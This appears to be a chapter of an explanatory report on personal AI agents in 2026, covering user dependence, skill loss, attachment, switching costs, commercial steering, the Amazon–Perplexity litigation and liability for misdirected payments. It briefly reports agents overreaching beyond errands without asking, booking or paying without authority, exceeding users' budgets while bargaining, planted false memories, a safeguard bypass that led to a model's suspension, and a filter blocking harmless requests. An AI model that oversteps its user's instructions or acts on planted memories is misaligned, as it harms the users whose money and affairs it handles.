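Users can reduce the risk by stating limits, since explicit boundaries worked much better than implied ones in both OpenAI's and AISI's tests. Adding "but don't change anything else" to "Move the dentist" takes a few seconds. However, a user can't foresee every shortcut, and compaction may drop the instruction, as it apparently did with Summer Yue's inbox. The harness could help enforce the limit by granting access separately for each errand. For the dentist errand, it would let the agent edit the dental entry and contact the clinic and the sister. Anything else would be blocked until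 the user agreed, so the agent would have to ask about the physiotherapy even if its training had taught it to continue without asking.

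## User dependence: skill, judgment and the cost of leaving

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on the user to do something, such as state a limit, read an approval request or notice that the physiotherapy session is missing from the calendar. Someone who handed over their calendar a year ago may have become worse at all of these. Dependence here means that a user could no longer stop using the agent, or check its work, without great difficulty. It takes four forms, each with its own cause.

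| Kind | How it develops | What becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | The user stops practising a task, or never learns it | Doing the task alone or spotting a mistake in it |
| Deference in judgment | The user accepts the agent's opinions without weighing them | Disagreeing with the agent |
| Emotional attachment | Frequent, friendly conversation begins to meet a need for company | Going without the conversation |
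| Practical lock-in | Notes, permissions and routines build up with one provider | Moving to another provider |

A retired accountant might be locked in to an agent without having lost any skill or feeling any affection for it. Better export tools would help the accountant, but not someone who talks to the agent because they are lonely.

Big companies had been selling personal agents for only a few months by late 2026, so most of the evidence comes from studies of chatbots, coding tools and medical software.

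### Learning a programming library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on Trio, also without AI.

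The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI that writes code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them.

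Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
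| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so curious people may have both asked more questions and learned more. But the two people in the group with the highest average also let the AI write their code. They differed from the group that scored 39% mainly in asking about the code afterwards, which added less than five minutes.

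The pilot runs also showed how hard it can be to get people to work without AI. In one, 35% of participants in the no-AI group used it anyway. In another, with clearer warnings, about 25% did. The participants were crowd workers, so they may have used AI to finish quickly rather than because they couldn't manage without it.

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, because people put less thought into instructing an agent than into questioning a chatbot. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly, and the other had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. The agent group built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Both groups then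 added features using only the chatbot. The agent group did little better, although they started from better code. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

Other trials have found that AI can help people learn. In one trial collected in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a practical test taken without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the outcome seems to depend on how people and AI divide the thinking, and that nobody yet knows whether delegation is eroding learning on a large scale.

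### Doctors who stop using AI

Colonoscopy provides some evidence on whether people lose a skill they already have. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of clinics that began using such software routinely. Afterward, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software, down from 28.4% before. Differences between the patients examined before and after the change could also explain some of the fall.

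In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the last was not reliably different from the first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, and neither group measurably gained or lost skill.

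Thirteen doctors are too few to settle the question. The results for the experienced ones are statistically compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Norwegian results therefore count against a loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller loss.

### When losing the skill of managing mail matters

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately or act on their values. Its example is navigating by the stars. Many people can no longer do this, but few are worse off, because they have GPS. By this standard, people can lose many of the skills of managing email without being disempowered. Someone who forgets how to filter newsletters or search for a booking number has lost very little and could relearn it in an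 afternoon.

The loss matters more when the user needs the skill to check the agent. Someone who has read a few of a clinic's bills, for example, is more likely to spot a wrong charge. Dependence also matters for people who never learned the skill. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so the results offer little reassurance about an 18-year-old whose agent has always dealt with the landlord.

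Users can also lose track of their own affairs while keeping all their skills. Balepur and colleagues distinguish between learning to program and understanding a particular program, and something similar applies to mail. After six months of delegation, a tenant can still write a good letter to the landlord but may not know what the agent has agreed about the rent. The tenant has to read the correspondence to find out, because practice won't restore that knowledge. It therefore makes sense for users to keep reading mail about money, health, housing and family, even if they delegate everything else.

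### Letting the AI decide

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgments, or take actions that didn't reflect their own values. Claude models classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

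Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. A few came back and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. This is probably an undercount, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

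The team also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but higher when a user had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings might therefore notice the messages users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

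A chatbot's user has to copy a message and press send, which leaves a last chance to think "I'd never say that to my sister". An agent with standing permission to send mail removes that chance. But most errands have little to do with anyone's values. On the scale used by Sharma and colleagues, a user who "outsources many decisions and actions across domains" counts as a severe case. Read literally, that describes many people who are happy with their personal agent, so a study of agents would need to separate routine errands, such as booking a dentist, from personal messages, such as apologies.

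People may also defer to software on questions of fact. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Sánchez reports that doctors reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, a model's errors misled even doctors trained in AI. These are single studies, and he treats them as preliminary. AI can still improve results overall. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without.

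Both can be true. Suppose a user correctly judges whether a bill is right 80% of the time, and an agent does so 95% of the time. If the user catches one in five of the agent's mistakes and otherwise accepts its verdicts, they will be right about 96% of the time. That is far better than before, even though the user working alone might have correctly judged most of the bills that the agent got wrong. The improvement assumes ordinary bills, not ones designed to fool the agent.

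### What the morning briefing leaves out

In the mammography experiments, the doctor could still see the whole image. Someone who reads Duet's morning briefing sees only what the agent has selected. The user can disagree with a briefing that puts an invoice above a letter from the school, but won't know to object if the briefing omits the letter. The letter is still in the inbox, but people use a briefing to avoid looking there.

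The selection can also reinforce itself. An agent that learns from what its user opens will get no sign of interest in messages it never shows. A friend who writes long, unhurried emails could drop out of the briefing simply because the user was busy one month. (The same power over what people see could let a company steer its users for profit, which comes up later.)

Showing the user a random sample of the omitted messages would help. Suppose the briefing omits 200 messages a week, two of which the user would have wanted to see. If the harness added back ten of the 200 at random each week, the user would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two that week, and about a 74% chance over three months. The sample would rarely show the user the school's letter in time, but it would eventually reveal that the agent was dropping mail from the school. The user could then add a rule,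 enforced outside the model, that mail from the school always appears.

### Attachment

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI tested whether a chatbot's voice affects how attached people become to it. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants earned $100 and that the team registered its questions in advance.

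The researchers measured emotional dependence, which includes feelings such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower at the end than those using text, and those using the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower. Both voice groups were also slightly less lonely than the text group. These small differences faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people than heavy users of text did.

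The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that a warm voice in itself makes people dependent. But people given the engaging voice used the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and in every group, people who used it longer were lonelier and more dependent. The researchers didn't control how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to longer use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall.

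An agent that only runs errands may still foster dependence. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than conversations on topics the user chose. However, discussing history with a chatbot for five minutes a day is quite different from having an agent answer one's mail. An agent that works well might also take less of its user's time than a chatbot does, which could make attachment less likely.

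More recently, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of attachment in 4,150 of the Claude conversations. Users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some kept "memory files" of anniversaries and shared history so that the relationship would continue across sessions. A personal agent keeps such notes automatically and can also contact its user first, so the rates from chatbots may not apply to it.

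### Why it is hard to change agents

Memory notes are the easiest part to move because they are mostly text. Muse's users can read theirs, OpenClaw users can copy the files, and ChatGPT users have been able to download their chat history since 2023. European law also gives people a right to take the data they provided to one company and pass it to another. According to regulators' guidance, this right doesn't cover conclusions the company has drawn itself, which might include Muse's note that a user responds better to nudges after 10 pm.

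Importing an old agent's notes into a new one also carries over any false memories an attacker has planted, so the notes are worth reading first. The old provider may keep its copy until the user deletes it.

Users can't transfer permissions to a new agent, because each access token works only for the software that requested it. They have to sign in and consent again for every connector, which is tedious but lets them drop permissions they no longer need. Unless they also revoke the old agent's access, two companies will be able to read their mail.

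Routines are even harder to move to a new agent. A user may have built up dozens of schedules, triggers and approval rules, and each maker stores these in its own way. Even if the user copies them all, a different model may interpret "tell me about anything urgent from school" differently. The user also has to learn which errands the new agent gets wrong and which of its approval requests they can safely skim, as they did with the old one.

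The effort of switching lets a provider charge more. If a user needs ten hours to switch and values each hour at $20, leaving costs $200. If the provider raises its price by $15 a month, moving to an equally good rival that still charges the old price would take more than 13 months to recover that $200, so many people would stay and pay the higher price.

### Outages and withdrawn models

An outage can be hard to notice when an agent messages its user only about things that need attention, because a broken agent is then as silent as one with nothing to report. A short daily message, even on quiet days, would solve this. Users can also put the few tasks that must not be missed, such as paying the rent, in an ordinary calendar as a backup. During an outage, their mail is still with the mail provider, so they can handle it themselves if they know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

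Claude Fable 5 shows how suddenly people can lose access to a model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government ordered that foreign nationals be barred from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it cut off all users.

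Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but on different terms. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that only through usage credits, which made it more expensive. A new safety filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement "a fragile truce".

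The suspension probably did little lasting harm to users, because nobody outside the company could have relied on Fable 5 for more than three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. But the suspension shows that a provider can lose permission to offer a model within hours, for reasons unrelated to most of its customers.

If the model behind a personal agent disappeared after two years of use, the provider could probably substitute an older one. The agent would keep working with all its permissions, but perhaps less carefully. In OpenAI's tests of overreach, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the newer GPT-6 Astra. A provider should tighten the agent's approval settings when it falls back on an older model. OpenClaw's users are better protected against losing a model because they can switch to another company's and keep their notes and connectors.

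### How an agent can increase independence

Relying on others is a normal part of life. People leave their taxes to an accountant, and in many couples only one person knows how the heating works. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and give the example of children who follow their parents' guidance. Someone who hands over their calendar to spend more time with their family may be acting on their values more fully than before.

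The argument is stronger for disabled people. Disability campaigners have long argued that independence means having control over one's life rather than doing everything unaided. A blind man might rely on a neighbour to read him letters from his clinic. If an agent reads them instead, he still relies on help, but he has more control over it because he can hear the letters when he likes and the neighbour no longer learns his diagnosis.

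Overloaded people can gain in a similar way. A woman who looks after two elderly parents may have no time to dispute a hospital bill. The skill studies compare people who use AI with people who do the work themselves, but without an agent she would probably just pay the bill. Delegating the dispute doesn't deprive her of practice, and it may save her money.

These users also have the most to lose if the service fails. Someone who delegated their mail for convenience can go back to reading it, but the blind man would need his neighbour again, and the neighbour may have moved away. Providers that market agents to disabled people should give long notice before withdrawing a feature and offer a human helpline during outages. Councils and health services should also be cautious about cutting a person's hours of human help because they have an agent.

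## Whose interests the agent serves, and who is liable

A person who lets an agent shop for them relies on the company that made it. If that company earns a commission on purchases, it gains when the agent picks a shop that pays one, whether or not that shop suits the user. Shops have their own interests too, and some refuse to deal with agents. When a payment goes wrong, the agent's maker and the shop each have a reason to leave the loss with someone else.

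### How the makers earn money

Meta sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, but Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. That tier allows up to 100 million tokens a week, according to SiliconANGLE. Muse carries no advertising, so Meta needs another source of income if most users never pay.

At the launch in September, Wang said Meta was exploring commerce. UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store* relays a Fortune report that Mark Zuckerberg now expects a small commission on transactions. Meta has partnerships with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy. Shopping is Muse's most common use. According to Zuckerberg's figures in Tyagi's *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*, more than 25% of active users shop with it, and the average purchase exceeds $200.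 If the commission were 2%, a free user who made five $200 purchases a month would bring in as much as a $20 subscriber.

How much a commission distorts the agent's choices depends on which shops pay it. If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would have no reason to prefer one shop to another. But it would still earn more when the user bought something than when the agent advised waiting for the sales, and more on a $300 pushchair than on a $200 one. If only some shops paid, Meta would also gain by sending customers to those shops.

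Google has a conflict of interest because it owns so many of the services involved in a purchase. Its agent can find a receipt in Gmail and pay with Google Pay, and Google sells advertising to many of the shops the agent might choose. Dealing with fewer companies can be convenient for the user, but an agent that always uses its maker's payment service may never mention that another card offers better protection.

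Subscriptions reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it. A company that charges a flat fee earns the same whether its agent compares two shops or twenty, but it spends less on computing if the agent stops at two.

There is no public evidence that Muse or Google's agent favours companies that pay, but outsiders would struggle to find such evidence because each user sees one recommendation and not the alternatives. A fair audit would give the agent the same request many times, change only which shop pays a commission, and count how often its recommendation changes.

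### What agents do when they shop and haggle

An agent can also serve its user badly even when no commission is involved. Microsoft researchers studied this in Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or home-repair firms among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Each customer's agent messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase by how well it met the customer's needs and how much it cost.

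The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did much worse with realistic search. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

This bias means a maker could steer purchases without telling the model to prefer any shop. A partner shop with a connector can answer in a second, while the agent may need a minute to click through another shop's website. If the agent takes the first decent offer, the partner gets the sale. The harness could prevent this by collecting all the offers before showing them to the model in random order.

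In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested how AI models shop by keeping the products on a page the same and randomly changing their positions, prices, ratings and labels. Position mattered a good deal, but different models favoured different places on the page. The models were less likely to buy a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to buy one the platform endorsed. Sellers could also increase sales by rewording a description to suit the user's request. Human shoppers have similar weaknesses, but a seller who finds wording that works on a popular model can use it to influence purchases for all of that model's users.

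A weaker model can get its user worse terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had models bargain as buyers and sellers. Stronger models got better prices, and some agents exceeded their user's budget. In Anthropic's later Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In some rounds, Anthropic randomly assigned people a stronger or weaker model. People with the stronger model generally sold for more and paid less, but both groups rated their deals as about equally fair.

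The sums in Project Deal were small, and colleagues may bargain more gently than a car dealer's software would. But if a company kept its best negotiating agent for subscribers, free users would pay slightly more for things and have no way of noticing.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its shop less than two weeks after the agent launched. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from Muse. Users who tried to shop there through Muse saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers.

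According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon complained that Meta hadn't asked permission, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says it hides passwords from Muse, but Amazon may object to Meta holding them at all.

An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, said that outside apps should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon also sends its own agent to other companies' shops, through a feature called Buy for Me. Amazon says that this agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. An opt-out rule is looser than the one Amazon wants Meta to follow, because it lets Amazon's agent buy from brands that have never heard of Buy for Me and so haven't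 agreed to take part.

Amazon also has a strong commercial reason for the block. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its annual revenue, and an agent can skip the ads and go straight to a product. Amazon has its own assistant to promote, Alexa for Shopping. Chief executive Andy Jassy says more than 400 million customers used it in the past year, according to JawaPos' *Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse* (2026).

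By late November the two companies were discussing an end to the block. UA.News reports that the main difficulties were advertising and the display of search results, and that it was unclear whether the companies would reach a deal. Jassy has said he might admit outside agents in return for a "fair exchange of value". The terms would matter to users, because if Meta agreed to have Muse give weight to Amazon's sponsored listings, advertising could shape what Muse bought even if Muse showed no ads itself.

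### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

No court has ruled on the Muse block, but Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, raises many of the same issues. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow this. Perplexity declined to add labels to the assistant's traffic that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California computer hacking laws.

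Perplexity argued that an agent inherits the permissions of the user who sends it. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs", The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Amazon replied that a customer can't authorise a third party to enter Amazon's computers. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*.

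The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how Comet works:

1. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser.
2. It sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser on the user's own computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

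The federal law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not the assistant, had accessed Amazon. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the judges considered abstract.

The ruling interprets two anti-hacking laws at an early stage of one case and doesn't create a general right to send an agent to a website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a company whose own servers contact the website may still be liable. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta can't simply rely on the reasoning that protected Perplexity, and neither can any other company whose agent uses a cloud browser. A dot that works through its user's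 linked PC looks more like Comet.

The decision therefore gives makers a legal reason to run agents on the user's computer, even though a separate cloud machine keeps a faulty agent away from the user's other files. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves wherever they run would avoid rewarding the riskier design.

Amazon can still enforce its conditions of use as a contract. LinkedIn lost an appeal over hacking law against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, but later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent ban. A shop can also enforce its terms against its customers by closing their accounts.

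The Ninth Circuit left its August decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether those claims are true.

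### Who pays when the deposit goes to the wrong clinic

Perplexity won its appeal by arguing that the user acts and the agent is only a tool. The same argument can hurt a user whose agent makes a bad payment, because it treats the payment as the user's own. The Ninth Circuit wasn't deciding who pays for such mistakes, but the loss has to fall on a person or a company, since software can't own money or be sued.

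Suppose the agent pays an $80 dental deposit to the wrong recipient. The cause affects whom the user should ask first:

| What went wrong | Where to ask first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the details and paid an unrelated clinic | The clinic that received the money | Finding the right person there and proving the mistake |
| A forged email supplied a fraudster's details | The card company or bank | The user may have approved the payment |
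| The agent booked a second clinic without authority | The second clinic, then the agent's maker | The clinic held a slot in good faith |

**The recipient** should normally return money it received by mistake. The second clinic has a better reason to keep the money, because it accepted a booking from a caller who seemed to speak for the patient, and it may have turned someone else away. US law has long allowed software to make contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't fail merely because an "electronic agent" took part, so long as the agent's actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act leaves open the hard question of whether an unauthorised booking is attributable to the user.

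The clinic that the user meant to pay has usually done nothing wrong, unless its poor security let a criminal send the false details from its own mail account.

**The payment firm's** duty depends mainly on whether the payment was authorised. In the United States, federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use by a person with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised, and someone who connects a wallet to an agent has given it at least some authority. Under the harsher debit-card rules, a customer who gave another person the means to pay generally isn't protected until the customer tells the bank to stop. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under these rules.

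European law also starts from consent. If the user didn't consent to a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and the user bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the user approved the forged clinic's details, the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number for ordinary bank transfers. This check could expose the forgery, provided the warning reaches the user and the agent doesn't dismiss it.

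Meta's promise that Link covers lost or damaged purchases wouldn't obviously help, because a deposit is neither.

**The agent's maker** is best placed to fix the fault, but often the hardest to claim against. Consumer software contracts commonly limit the maker's liability to a small sum. European law restricts unfair terms and requires digital services to work as promised, even when the customer provides personal data instead of paying money. The usual remedies are to fix the service, reduce its price or let the customer end the contract, but compensation for the $80 would depend on national law. US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties could have dealt with the risk in a contract.

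A user who lost $80 would probably give up before reaching court. If the maker promised to refund payments outside the user's recorded instructions, that would help the user more than a legal right that costs hundreds of dollars to enforce. It would also give the maker a reason to prevent such payments.

### What AP2 would record

Such a promise needs a reliable record of the instructions. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide one. AP2 is an open standard for *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital records. Anyone with the right key can check who signed a mandate and whether someone has altered it.

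If the clinic's booking system supported AP2, the user could authorize a payment in two ways. When present, the user would sign a mandate for the amount and recipient on the clinic's final bill. To let the agent pay unattended, the user would sign a mandate in advance that set limits, such as one deposit of up to $100 to a named clinic. The payment network would also receive a record showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

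In the unauthorised booking, the signed limits would name one clinic and the payment another, so the user could prove that the agent had exceeded its instructions. The payment firm could also refuse the payment. In the case of the forged email, AP2 might weaken the user's case. If the user had signed a mandate for the fraudster's account, the record would prove that they approved it but wouldn't show that they had been deceived.

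AP2 supplies evidence, but contracts, card-network rules and national law determine who bears the loss. It also can't help when a clinic takes card numbers over the phone.

### Rules in force and rules still to come

Most of the law that applied to personal agents in late 2026 was older than the products. A few newer rules deal with AI or software directly:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for a personal agent |
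|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Makers need a legal basis to handle personal data, including other people's |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Applies since August 2026 | A receptionist must be able to tell that the caller is an AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 | Treats software as a product, but covers injury, property and lost data, not a misdirected deposit |
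| EU payment reform | Negotiators agreed in November 2025; not yet applicable | Would extend refunds to people tricked by someone posing as their bank |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made it easier to prove fault |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | A company can't defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously |
| AP2 and refund guarantees | Voluntary, or binding only by contract | Protection varies by company |

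AB 316 would stop a maker from blaming the agent for the wrong booking, but the user would still have to show that the maker owed them a duty and breached it. Ropes & Gray reported growing interest in Congress and the states in laws written for agents, but treated new federal legislation as an open question.

Laws on advertising cover some kinds of steering. EU consumer law requires companies to disclose paid placement in search results, and US law prohibits deceptive business practices in general. An undisclosed commission that changes an agent's choice could break either rule, but a disclosed one could be legal and still leave the user with a worse pushchair.

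### The sister's rights over her page

Data-protection law also governs what the user's sister can do about the page an agent keeps on her. A private person who uses an agent for purely personal matters is largely exempt from the GDPR, just as someone who keeps an address book is. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the agent.

The maker's duties depend on whether it decides why and how to use the data. When the user types "remember that my sister drives a van", the maker could plausibly argue that it only stores notes on the user's instructions. That argument is much weaker when its software searches the mail every hour and starts a page of notes without being asked.

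If the maker does decide, it needs a legal basis for using the sister's data, and she has neither consented nor signed a contract. It would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against hers. This may be enough for a phone number but not for her bad back, because health data needs explicit consent or another specific exception. She could also ask for a copy of the page, object to it or ask for its deletion. Meta says it doesn't store non-users' information in a way that reasonably identifies them, and it could then give this as the reason it can't find her page. Britain, where Muse is on sale, has kept broadly the same rules.

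The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's law gives residents a right to learn what a large company has collected about them, but its right to deletion covers only what the company collected *from* them. The agent took the sister's details from her sibling's mailbox, so a company could argue that she has no right to have them deleted.

American plaintiffs have begun to use older eavesdropping laws. A proposed class action filed on 27 November accuses Perplexity of sending itself the full address of each page Comet users visited, even after they switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that the plaintiffs want $5,000 for each violation of California's privacy law. The court hasn't ruled on the claims.
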